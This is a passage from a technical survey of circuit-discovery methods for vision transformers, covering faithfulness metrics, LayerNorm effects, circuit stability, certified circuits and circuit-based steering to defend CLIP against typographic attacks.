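The recovered logit difference works like the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's score $f$. Seth and colleagues use the score on the corrupted input as its zero point. Suppose the zebra logit leads by 10 on the clean photograph, by 4 on the inpainted one and by 9 in the circuit. The circuit keeps 90% of the raw margin but recovers only (9 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 83% of what the zebra contributed. An empty circuit would keep 40% of the raw margin and recover nothing. A negative value means the circuit's score is below the corrupted input's. If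 the clean and corrupted scores are almost equal, the ratio is meaningless, and Seth and colleagues' software marks it as invalid.

To test necessity, an experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this test for 75 copying circuits in language models. Ablation reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of them, and to at most one correct answer in 225 for the other six. A circuit can pass this test while containing many useless edges, because losing a single vital edge may be enough to destroy the behaviour. A sufficient circuit can also fail the test if the model has redundant components. For example, if the circuit includes only one of two interchangeable stripe-detecting heads, ablating it leaves the zebra prediction intact.

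Necessity tests also need a control, because ablating nodes anywhere in a model can damage it. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of DeiT-III's nodes with their averages, the model kept 76% of its accuracy. Under the same ablation, versions with 90% of their weights pruned kept only 1% or 2%. Almost any set of nodes would therefore look necessary in the pruned models.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows how much of its score comes from size alone. Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random ones with the same number of edges, which a randomly chosen circuit would do only about once in 101 attempts. This comparison is weak, however, because the random edges did not have to connect to one another, so many of them probably led nowhere. The trained circuits also clearly outperformed Zhang's random circuits, which are a harder test because they have the same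 number of nodes as the real circuit at each location in each block.

Seth and colleagues express the gap between a circuit's score and the scores of random circuits as a z-score, $z = (y_{\mathrm{circuit}} - \bar y_{\mathrm{rand}})/\sigma_{\mathrm{rand}}$, where $\bar y_{\mathrm{rand}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random circuits' scores. A circuit can have a high z-score and still perform poorly. If random circuits average 1% accuracy with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a circuit with 31% accuracy has a z-score of 30, even though it fails on most images.

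### Accuracy on images of the target class

Żukowska and colleagues adopt a definition of faithfulness that calls for a different performance measure from the one that guided the search. Vi-CD meets this condition because its search uses the target logit and its final test uses accuracy on images of the target class. Żukowska and colleagues use only images that the full model classifies correctly, so a circuit's accuracy is also the share of performance it retains.

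But both measures use only zebra photographs, so a circuit that raised the zebra logit on every image would score well on both.

The inpainted pairs make the simplest version of this failure unlikely. An edge that adds the same amount to the zebra logit on every image has the same value on the clean and inpainted photographs, so patching it changes nothing and the search removes it. But an edge that responds to any large animal changes when the zebra disappears, and the search may keep it. Such edges, together with grassland information from the ablated part of the model, could make zebra the top prediction for a photograph of a zebra and also for one of an antelope on the same grass. To check for this, one could run the circuit on antelope photographs, take the ablated values from the same photographs with the antelopes painted out, and count how often zebra is the top prediction.

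Correct answers on target-class images also can't show whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. If the full model labels a blurred zebra as a horse, a faithful circuit should do so too, but Żukowska and colleagues discard such photographs before the search. They also don't describe a separate set of test images. A search that makes about two thousand choices using 128 photographs could fit peculiarities of those photographs, so accuracy on new ones would be a better measure.

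### Tests with two classes

Żukowska and colleagues ran further experiments on OpenCLIP that come closer to testing discrimination. For each of the ten Imagenette classes, they extracted 20 circuits and kept those with more than 80% accuracy. They merged circuits from two classes, making eight unions for each pair, and tested the unions on images of both classes. They used random circuits of similar size for comparison, and concluded that the unions can classify the two classes without further training.

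This test excludes a circuit that gives the same answer for every image, since that would score at most 50% on equal numbers of images from the two classes. It doesn't show that each of the merged circuits recognises its own class. Suppose the church circuit gives church a score of 5 on every image, while the parachute circuit gives parachute a score of 10 on parachutes and 0 on churches. Together they classify every image correctly, although the church circuit doesn't detect churches. Testing each circuit separately on images of both classes would reveal this.

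The choice of classes also makes the test easy. Imagenette includes one dog, the English springer, along with objects such as golf balls and petrol pumps. A springer circuit that responded to any dog could do well in all nine of its pairs. Pairing the springer with the other dog breeds in Żukowska and colleagues' study would make the test harder.

They also searched for circuits directly on mixed sets, with half the images from each class. Most of the edges they found were also in the circuits for the individual classes. This overlap suggests that the class circuits contain much of what the model uses to tell the two classes apart, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't show how often the springer circuit alone would label a church as a springer.

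### Agreement with the model's own decisions

Zhang judges a circuit by whether it matches the full model's decisions, including its mistakes, on images of the circuit's own class and other classes. A circuit therefore scores lower if it labels a horse as a zebra when the full model doesn't.

The measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

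Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree about whether the image shows the class, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each gave "yes" answers at its own overall rate but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters when a model rarely predicts the class. Take three invented cases with 100 images each:

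| "Yes" answers by model and circuit | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 20 each | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 20 by the model, none by the circuit | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The circuit in the last row never predicts the class, yet it agrees with the model on 80% of images.

Zhang trains circuits on the model's decisions instead of labels because training on labels can produce a circuit that does something the model doesn't do. In one experiment, Zhang used labels to train a circuit to give a high logit for the target class on images of an unrelated class, as if training a zebra circuit to respond to castles. The circuit reached 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19.0% of the nodes. When Zhang assigned labels at random, so that there was no rule to learn, accuracy stayed near chance at 52.5%.

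Choosing which nodes to ablate can therefore create a new rule inside a fixed model. In a model with 90% of its weights pruned, circuits trained on labels separated their class with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself. Such a circuit may classify well, but it can't be a faithful account of what the model does.

Training a circuit on the model's own decisions removes the reward for improving on the model, but the circuit may still reach those decisions differently, since an invented rule could agree with the model on most images. Drori raised this kind of concern in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. As Zhang summarises the argument, circuits learned through masks can follow rules that the model doesn't compute, exploit LayerNorm, or generalise differently from the model. Zhang's method addresses the first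 two problems. Testing for differences in generalisation would require images unlike those used in training, such as zebras in snow.

### How LayerNorm makes up for missing parts

LayerNorm can amplify the signal from a small circuit when the rest of the model is ablated. Replacing most nodes' activations with their averages tends to shrink the vectors in the residual stream, because averages vary less than activations on individual images. LayerNorm divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so a smaller vector is divided by a smaller number, and the signal from the circuit comes out larger than it would in the full model.

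In a hypothetical vector with four entries, background information contributes (4, −4, 0, 0) and stripes contribute (0, 0, 1, −1), so the full vector is (4, −4, 1, −1). LayerNorm, ignoring its learned parameters, divides this vector by its standard deviation, 2.92. The circuit being tested ablates the background completely and keeps either all or half of the stripe signal.

| What remains | Scale | Stripe entry after ordinary LayerNorm | Stripe entry after dividing by the full model's scale |
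|---|---|---|---|
| Background and stripes | 2.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| All of the stripe signal | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.34 |
| Half of the stripe signal | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.17 |

With ordinary LayerNorm, the circuit that lost half the stripe signal passes on the same stripe entry as the circuit that kept all of it, and both entries are four times as large as the full model's. If a sufficiency test allows this rescaling, a circuit can leave out many stripe-detecting nodes without losing accuracy.

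Real circuits make use of this. When Zhang took circuits trained on labels with ordinary LayerNorm and fixed every scale at the full model's value, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the unpruned model. It fell by 19.2 points in the model with 70% of its weights pruned and by 11.3 points in the model with 90% pruned. Because the effect differs between models, it can also distort comparisons of their circuit sizes.

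Zhang couldn't simply fix the scale during training. Averages can sometimes make a vector much larger than it was in the full model, and dividing that vector by the old, smaller scale then produces numbers too large for the computer to represent. With the scale fixed, 9 of the circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang's solution is a clamp that divides by

$$\max(s_{\mathrm{clean}}, s)$$

where $s_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the full model's scale on the same image and $s$ is the current one. LayerNorm can still shrink an oversized vector, but it can't amplify an undersized one beyond what the full model would do. The drawback is that every test needs a run of the full model to supply the scales, so the circuit doesn't work on its own.

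In the dense model, circuits trained with the clamp had an average kappa of 0.78 when tested with it and 0.63 when tested without it. These circuits already reproduced the model's decisions without amplification, and removing the clamp allowed amplification to change the size of the signals they depended on. The fall in kappa shows that a faithfulness score applies only under the conditions of its test. The loss from fixing the scales of label-trained circuits is better evidence that training can exploit LayerNorm. In models with 90% of the weights pruned, kappa fell only from 0.74 to about 0.70.

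The problem is probably smaller for Vi-CD, because it replaces ablated activations with those from an inpainted photograph. These are roughly the size that later layers normally receive, whereas averaging removes much of the variation. But activations from two photographs can still combine in unusual ways, and Żukowska and colleagues don't measure how LayerNorm scales change in their circuits.

### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

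A circuit can always be made smaller by letting it reproduce the model less well, so sizes are only comparable between circuits that are about equally faithful. For each class, Zhang sets a target equal to the lowest kappa among the trained circuits of the models being compared. Zhang then ranks the nodes in each circuit by their learned mask values, removes those with the lowest values, and keeps the smallest circuit that still reaches the target.

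For the American alligator, the dense model's circuit has a kappa of 0.72, and the least faithful circuit from a pruned model has a kappa of 0.68. With 0.68 as the target, the dense model's circuit shrinks from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%. The average target over all 100 classes is 0.69.

Vi-CD's thresholds ensure that each class's circuit reaches at least 80% performance, but performance can still differ between classes. If the zebra circuit has 98% accuracy and the poodle circuit has 82%, the zebra circuit may be larger only because it is more accurate. This is less of a problem for Żukowska and colleagues' comparison of Vi-CD with EAP-IG because they plot accuracy over a range of circuit sizes.

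Matching makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't find the smallest possible circuit. Zhang doubled the penalty on size and trained new circuits for the dense model. Across the 18 classes compared, these circuits reached the same kappa as trimmed ones with 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes. The dense model's average of 15.0% is therefore useful for comparing models under the same procedure, but it greatly overstates how many nodes a class needs.

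### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores change with the ablation. Seth and colleagues stress that changing the ablation can therefore also reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so their software reports results for several kinds of ablation instead of a single score.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a more recent example. Its search for copying circuits replaced the values on ablated edges with values from corrupted inputs. Under the same ablation, circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When the replacement values were averages, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across models. When they were zeros, it fell almost to chance in the largest models. No single score shows how well a circuit works, because each score depends partly on the replacement values.

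In Zhang's vision model, circuits for 20 classes contained 19.8% of the nodes when activations from images of other classes replaced the ablated ones, and about 15% when averages did. A plausible explanation is that activations from another image carry misleading evidence, so the circuit needs more nodes to overcome it.

Scores also depend on how much of a component the test keeps. Suppose a Vi-CD circuit includes one edge from a head in layer 1. An edge-level test keeps only that edge and ablates the head's other connections, while a source-level test keeps all 24 of the head's outgoing edges. For the language circuits, source-level tests raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Vi-CD uses the stricter edge-level test. Zhang's circuits consist of nodes with all their outgoing connections, so their fidelity isn't directly comparable with Vi-CD's.

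The performance measure may also affect which search method looks best. When matched in size to ACDC's copying circuits, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger language models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. Vi-CD's lead over EAP-IG on images was also measured by accuracy, whereas attribution methods did well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses logit differences.

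### Restoring the weights that pruning removed

Every test so far ablates activations, which is also how the search found the circuit. Zhang adds a test that works on the weights instead. If a class depends on its circuit, then restoring the circuit's weights in a model damaged by pruning should recover the model's ability to recognize that class.

Zhang first removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without retraining. One version used Wanda, which removes weights for which the weight's size multiplied by the size of its input is low. Another used magnitude pruning, which considers only the weight's size. Zhang measured the damage to each class as the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives the class on its 50 validation images. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights to their original values and measured how much of the damage this undid.

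A weight counts as inside a circuit if both of the nodes it connects belong to it. Zhang restored a random sample of the weights inside the class's own circuit and compared the result with three main controls:

- equally many weights from the circuits of other classes
- equally many weights from random sets of nodes, with the same number of nodes at each location as the circuit
- weights outside the circuit, matched to the restored ones by layer and by the score that pruning had used to rank them

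Under Wanda, each sample contained on average 3.6% of the weights in the blocks' linear layers (about 3 million), and the rest of the model stayed pruned.

Restoring the weights from a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over 100 classes. None of the main controls undid more than 42%. The American alligator class had the largest drop under Wanda. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring its own circuit's weights brought accuracy back to 92% and undid 79% of the drop in log-probability, while restoring weights from other classes' circuits undid 28% of that drop.

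The matched control rules out the explanation that the circuit simply contains weights important for every class. In some layers, though, too few weights lay outside the circuit to match the sample exactly. When Zhang repeated the comparison with exactly equal numbers of weights in each layer and score range, the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage under Wanda, and the control weights undid 8%.

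A harder comparison uses weights chosen for the class without a circuit. Zhang scored the removed weights on 256 training images of the class and restored the highest-scoring ones, again as many as for the circuit.

| Weights restored | Damage undone, Wanda | Damage undone, magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Own circuit, new sample | 95% | 82% |
| Highest Wanda scores on images of the class | 65% | 55% |
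| Largest weight-times-gradient scores in the dense model | 39% | 66% |
| Signed gradient scores in the pruned model | −40% | −235% |

The best of these scores undid about two thirds of the damage, far more than the main controls did. The circuit's advantage is smaller here. Under magnitude pruning, it beat the dense model's gradient scores in 73 of 100 classes.

A repair also needs checking on images of other classes. Signed gradient scores identify weights whose restoration should raise the class's score. Restoring those weights made the pruned model assign the class to most images of other classes, an increase of 60 to 80 percentage points, and for some classes it also made the score on the class's own images much worse. Restoring the circuit's weights increased assignments of the class to other images by 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the circuits contain weights their classes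 depend on, and that restoring them doesn't simply raise the class's score for every image.

The experiment is less informative about whether the circuit is necessary. It shows that weights inside the circuit can repair most of the damage in a model that still has 30% of its original weights. Removing only those weights from the intact model would test more directly whether the model needs them to recognize the class. Steering experiments on OpenCLIP come closer to this test because they suppress signals along a circuit's edges while the rest of the model keeps running.

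## How circuits vary between classes and between runs

Researchers usually compare two circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their edges, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The circuits may be for different classes, such as zebra and horse, or for the same class but found using different photographs. If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 150, their similarity is 150/250, or 0.6.

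The similarity expected by chance depends on the circuits' size. Two circuits that each keep a random 10% of the edges share about 1% of the graph's edges and together cover 19%, so they score about 0.05. If each kept 30%, they would score about 0.18.

### Overlap between classes

In OpenCLIP, Żukowska and colleagues found that the Pembroke corgi circuit shared many more edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the circuits for the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for the rifle and the assault rifle, and overlapped little with those for animals. They conclude that the model reuses pathways for related classes. The pattern was similar when they compared only the edges found in every repeated search for a class.

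This is plausible, since two corgis have nearly the same fur, ears and muzzle. But Jaccard similarity also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If one circuit has 100 edges and the other has 200, their similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. OpenCLIP's search threshold is lower for the corgis than for some other classes, which tends to make the corgi circuits larger. Size may therefore account for part of the gap between dogs and other classes. Subtracting the similarity of random circuits with the same two sizes would correct for some of this.

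Zhang found a much weaker form of the same tendency in DeiT-III. The 100 classes belong to 13 groups, such as mammals, vehicles and food. Circuits from the same group were on average only 0.023 more similar than circuits from different groups (95% interval 0.013 to 0.033). The groups are broad, and the mammals include a golden retriever, a killer whale and a flying fox, which have much less in common than two corgis. Zhang also compares nodes instead of edges.

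In DeiT-III, about 1,970 nodes (2.66% of the total) appear in at least 90 of the 100 class circuits. Only 0.19% of nodes appear that often in Zhang's matched random circuits, so this shared core is about 14 times as large as expected by chance. It is about 18% of the size of an average class circuit.

These nodes probably do work needed to recognise almost any object, so much of a zebra circuit isn't specific to zebras. The core grew to 11.9% of the nodes when Zhang trained circuits to choose among all 1,000 classes instead of separating one class from the rest. The two procedures also differed in other ways, such as how they handled LayerNorm, so the change of task may not explain the whole increase.

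### Joining two class circuits

If each class had its own separate mechanism, merging two class circuits should give a model that recognises both classes. Żukowska and colleagues merged pairs of class circuits in OpenCLIP, and the merged circuits distinguished their two classes without further training. The researchers take this as a sign that the model organises its computation into "separable mechanisms rather than entangled representations".

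Żukowska and colleagues' other experiment on pairs fits that reading less well. They searched directly on mixed sets of images from two classes, then checked whether each edge they found had also appeared in any of the single-class circuits for the first class, the second class, both or neither. In every pair, the largest group was the edges that had appeared for both classes. Much of a circuit for telling churches from parachutes therefore consists of edges that church circuits and parachute circuits share.

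The circuits for churches and parachutes may differ in what their shared edges carry. The same edge could carry information about a steeple in one photograph and a canopy in another, and comparing sets of edges can't detect this. The merged circuits show that two sets of edges can work together, but not that each set is a separate mechanism.

### One class, twenty searches

To see how much a circuit depends on the images used to find it, Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches for each class, each with a different sample of 128 images. The circuits from these runs had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, which for circuits of 200 edges means 150 to 178 edges in common. These similarities are far above the chance level, which is about 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the edges. Circuits for the same class were also clearly more similar to each other than to circuits for other classes. This comparison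 is more informative than the one with chance, because circuits for different classes share edges too.

Across the Imagenette classes, 34.5% of "all edges" appeared in 90–100% of the runs for the same class. "All edges" probably means the edges that appeared in at least one run, because 34.5% of the whole graph would be about 700 edges. A rough calculation supports this. If 1,000 edges appeared in at least one run, with 345 in every run and each of the others in a random half of the runs, each circuit would have about 672 edges. Two circuits would share about 509 of the 836 edges found in either, a similarity of 0.61, and about half of each circuit would be edges found in every run. Żukowska and colleagues describe the stable edges as recurring "regardless of distributional shifts", but the experiment didn't test that, because the photographs in all the runs came from the same distribution.

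Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. In both ViT-B and OpenCLIP, most edges from heads to attention inputs or MLP blocks appeared in fewer than half of the runs. One likely reason is that each layer has only one MLP block but twelve heads, which can do overlapping work. The figure may also exaggerate the instability. An edge that no run selects has a frequency of zero, so if Żukowska and colleagues counted such edges, their "unstable" category includes edges that are reliably absent.

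Learned masks also vary between runs. When Zhang extracted circuits twice with the images in the same order, the two sets of nodes had a similarity of 0.65, although their sizes agreed. Even two identical runs on a graphics processor differed in about 3% of node decisions. Because a class circuit contains only about 15% of the nodes, two circuits that disagree on 3% of all nodes have a similarity of only about 0.8. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of circuits and how much they share, but not which nodes they contain. This noise also reduces the overlap between related classes, which may be one reason the effect of semantic groups was so small.

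### Why repeated searches disagree

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from which images are sampled. When Żukowska and colleagues increased the number of images per search from 8 to 128, the similarity between runs rose at every step. One would expect this if many edges have effects close to the threshold. ViT-B's threshold for zebras is 0.0551. Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.065, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs. The measured average would fall below the threshold about 39% of the time with 8 photographs and about 13% of the time with 128. Each wrong decision also changes the graph on which the search tests later edges, so small differences can grow.

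Running the search with many more than 128 images would test whether sampling is the only reason the runs differ. If it is, similarity should approach 1 as the samples grow. Zhang's repeated extractions suggest that some disagreement would remain, at least for learned masks. Search order can also affect the result, since reordering the heads changes the circuit that ACDC finds in language models. But if every Vi-CD run visits the edges in the same order, that order can only affect which circuit the runs tend towards, not how they differ from each other.

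Żukowska and colleagues favour another explanation, which is that the model is redundant. On this view, several partly overlapping sets of edges can do the same job, and each search finds one of them. They suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits instead of a single correct one.

Researchers can test whether redundancy explains the variation by keeping only the edges common to all the circuits. Suppose half of the zebra circuits contain one route for information about stripes, and the other half contain a different route that works equally well. The common edges would then include neither route and should fail to recognise zebras. If the edges that vary are merely unnecessary, the common edges should work almost as well as a whole circuit.

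*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a test of this kind on its 75 copying circuits. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared across most of the token-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Most of the edges that varied therefore contributed very little, so different edges aren't automatically evidence of alternative routes. The test doesn't rule out redundancy, because an edge that most searches select stays in the shared set even if the model has a substitute for it. Żukowska and colleagues don't report how accurate their stable edges are on their own, so the same test would be worth running on ViT-B. A more direct test would ablate each suspected route separately and then both together. If the routes are redundant, only removing both should seriously reduce performance.

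### When the data fit many circuits

The search criteria may also allow more than one circuit. A circuit that only has to be small and faithful often isn't identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that no number of photographs would settle which circuit to choose. If a model had ten independent places where either of two edges was enough, it would have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 equally faithful circuits of the same size. A tolerance such as Vi-CD's 80% performance target allows still more circuits, because a search can then drop edges that have some effect.

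The evidence that circuits vary between runs comes mainly from language models and toy examples. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation in some toy models and found that several different circuits could meet the usual criteria at once. In the copying experiments, which used trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, repeated searches on the same kind of prompt gave different edges that performed the same computation. Internal activations from prompts with rare tokens could also replace those from prompts with common tokens, and vice versa.

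To check whether its tests could detect different mechanisms, the same study trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The method then found differences in both the edges and the behaviour of the circuits, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. It could still have missed small differences in the copying experiments, because the transfer test reliably detected only accuracy advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The study also didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

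The copying circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, yet the study found no reliable evidence of different mechanisms. Low overlap between the corgi and revolver circuits is therefore not enough to show that the model recognises the two classes differently. A better test would be to run the revolver circuit on photographs of corgis. If it labelled them correctly about as often as the corgi circuit did, the differing edges would be mostly incidental.

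Perfect agreement between runs would not prove that a circuit is complete. If every run tests interchangeable edges in the same order, twenty runs could return the same circuit with half of the mechanism missing.

### Certified circuits

Since searches vary with their images, one remedy is to keep only the parts that almost every sample supports. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee. They use randomised smoothing, a technique that runs an algorithm many times on randomly altered inputs and trusts only the results that stay consistent. For image models, the procedure is as follows:

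1. Take 50 images of a class and delete each one with probability 0.6, which leaves 20 on average.
2. Run an ordinary circuit search on the remaining images and record which neurons it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Include a neuron if the statistics show that its chance of selection is above 95%, and exclude it if the chance is below 5%. Treat anything in between as undecided and leave it out of the circuit.

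The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the original set of images, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image. If $\tau$ is the required share of selections and $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ the probability of deletion, the number of edits covered is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, so $r$ is 1. Replacing one photograph affects a subsample only if that photograph survives the deletion, which happens 40% of the time. A neuron's chance of selection can therefore fall by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, and the search would still select it more often than not. Two replacements could lower the chance to 0.31.

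Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that a certified neuron stays certified after the edit, but they prove only that it stays in the majority. If its chance of selection fell to 0.6, it would no longer meet the 95% requirement, and repeating the procedure would leave it out as undecided. Undecided neurons could also become certified. The guarantee is still useful, but it doesn't ensure that the whole circuit would stay the same.

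In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, certified circuits were smaller and scored higher than ordinary ones. The table gives the best accuracy across all circuit sizes and, in brackets, the share of neurons kept.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70.0%) | 95% (33.6%) |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong | 7% | 60% (40.0%) | 94% (34.2%) |
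| ImageNet-O: objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 81% | 93% (70.0%) | 98% (41.7%) |

Anani and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But their accuracy measure has the same weakness as Vi-CD's, because it uses only images assigned to the circuit's own class. This is a serious concern for the ImageNet-O result, because no ImageNet label is correct for those images. A score of 98% there means that the circuits assigned their class to pictures of something else. The scores on ordinary ImageNet also come from the photographs that Anani and colleagues used to find the circuits.

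The gains were much smaller in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where the "neurons" were the 768 output channels of each MLP block. The best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points, and both kinds already did best at small sizes.

The method can also certify edges. Anani and colleagues applied it to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and kept 100% accuracy on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. These certificates covered 9 to 50 edits. Covering 50 edits required giving each of 100 prompts a 99% chance of deletion, which left one prompt per search on average. Such heavy deletion worsened ResNet-101 circuits found from 50 images, but with 1,000 images, circuits certified for 59 edits outperformed ordinary ones.

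Certified circuits barely vary between random seeds. Over 40 repetitions, their average similarity was 0.973, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for Vi-CD. The two figures are not directly comparable because each Vi-CD run used a new sample of photographs, whereas every certified run started from the same 50 images and changed only the random deletions. Averaging over 1,000 subsamples removes most of the randomness from those deletions.

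Leaving out unstable components can also remove a feature from the circuit when several components in the model detect it. If a search selects one stripe detector in half of the subsamples and an equivalent one in the other half, neither reaches the 95% threshold, and the certified circuit contains no stripe detector. A stable component can still respond to a misleading cue. In the circuit for digital watches, certification removed neurons that responded to hands and wrists, but it would keep a grass detector in a zebra circuit if nearly every zebra photograph showed grass.

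Nobody has combined certification with Vi-CD, and doing so would take a lot of computation. For ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues score every neuron once per image and reuse the scores in all 1,000 subsamples, so certification takes only about 2.4 times as long as one search. Vi-CD's sequential tests can't reuse results this way. With 128 images and the same deletion rate, 1,000 searches would need about 104 million passes through ViT-B for a single class.

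## Steering a model through its circuits

A circuit is useful if changing it corrects a fault in the model, even when repeated searches return different edges. Żukowska and colleagues test this with typographic attacks on CLIP. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which CLIP labels a cat as a goose because the word "Goose" appears on the photograph.

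The captions that CLIP learns from may repeat words visible in the image, such as the name on a shop sign. Reading text therefore helps the image encoder, but it also lets a written word override the object in the image. This could be dangerous in medicine. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that adding text to images of skin lesions reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma detector from 84.1% to 62.1%.

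Żukowska and colleagues attacked OpenCLIP with the names of 29 ImageNet classes, written as one large text, as many small texts or along the image border. They built defences only for the words that worked reasonably well as attacks.

### Removing the effect of a word

The defence against a word has three steps:

1. Run Vi-CD on pairs of images with and without the word, treating the image with text as the clean one, to find the circuit behind the error.
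2. Store the outputs of the circuit's components on 160 such pairs. Scale each output to length 1, subtract the output without text from the output with text, and average the differences.
3. When classifying a new image, measure how far each component's output points in this average direction, and subtract some or all of that part.

The second step gives a separate direction $v_{j,p}$ for every component $j$ and position $p$. If $h_p$ is the component's output at that position, the third step computes

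$$c_p = \frac{h_p\cdot v_{j,p}}{\lVert v_{j,p}\rVert^2+\varepsilon}, \qquad h_p^{\mathrm{steered}} = h_p - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_{j,p}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the ReLU, an output that points away from the direction stays as it is.

Suppose a component's output has only two entries, the first larger for animals and the second larger for the written word. On one pair, the output is (3, 4) with text and (5, 0) without. Scaled to length 1, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and their difference is (−0.4, 0.8). If the other pairs give the same difference, that difference is the direction $v$, with a squared length of 0.8.

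A new image with the word on it produces (2, 4). Its dot product with $v$ is 2 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.8 = 2.4, so $c$ is 2.4/0.8 = 3. At a steering strength of 1, the steered output is (2, 4) − 3 × (−0.4, 0.8) = (3.2, 1.6), which has no component along $v$. At a strength of 0.5, it is (2.6, 2.8). An image without the word might produce (4, 1), for which $c$ is −1, so steering doesn't change it.

Because $c$ divides by the squared length of $v$, only the direction of $v$ affects the result. Żukowska and colleagues also tried scaling after the subtraction, and replacing the average with the most typical single difference. All variants worked, though scaling first worked best.

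Using a separate direction for each position could limit the defence. If the word always appeared near the bottom of the images used in the second step, the directions for patches at the top might contain little information about the word, and the defence might miss it when it appears elsewhere.

### What the defence costs

Attack success is the share of images with added text that the model assigns to the written class. These are averages over the attack words, before and after steering:

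| Text used in the attack | Attack success | Accuracy on images with text | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Text along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength that cut attack success by 90%, so the large falls in the second column result from that choice. The loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative. Steering against large text lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, while steering against border text lowers it by 7.2 points, which is probably too much for a model that rarely encounters such attacks.

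The smaller losses in clean accuracy are imprecise because each test draws its own random batches of images. The unsteered model's clean accuracy shouldn't depend on the attack word, yet it varies between about 56% and 58%. Even with large text, steering recovers only about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack, and many of the remaining errors must involve classes other than the written one.

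The reported results contain two discrepancies. The text describes 13 effective words, but the detailed results list only 12, and the averages in the table match those 12. The second discrepancy, in the starting success rates, is harder to explain. In a separate test of attack strength, the same 12 words succeeded on average 39% of the time as large text, 61% as small texts and 67% along the border, but in the steering experiments all three styles start at about 39%. Possibly every steering test used images with large text, and only the circuits and directions came from the other styles. The border result would then measure how well a defence against border text works on large text, which could partly explain its larger downside. Żukowska and colleagues instead attribute the downside to border text being more intrusive.

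Each defence is also built for a known word. The experiments don't show whether removing the direction for "orange" protects against "espresso". An attacker can choose any word, so a practical defence would need directions that also work for words it wasn't built on.

### What the random controls establish

Steering changes many activations at once, and a large enough change might weaken an attack wherever it was applied. To check for this, Żukowska and colleagues ran the same procedure on random sets of edges, each the same size as the circuit. As steering strength increased, the model lost about as much accuracy as with the real circuit, but attack success fell much less. Random sets drawn only from outside the circuit weakened the attack even less. Attack success generally stayed high until the model's performance collapsed, and strong steering up to the middle layers sometimes raised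 it.

The controls are good evidence that the location of the intervention matters. The steering results also suggest that the model needs the circuit, which a faithfulness score can't show. Steering blocks most attacks while the rest of the model keeps running, so any other routes for the same word are apparently too weak to replace the circuit.

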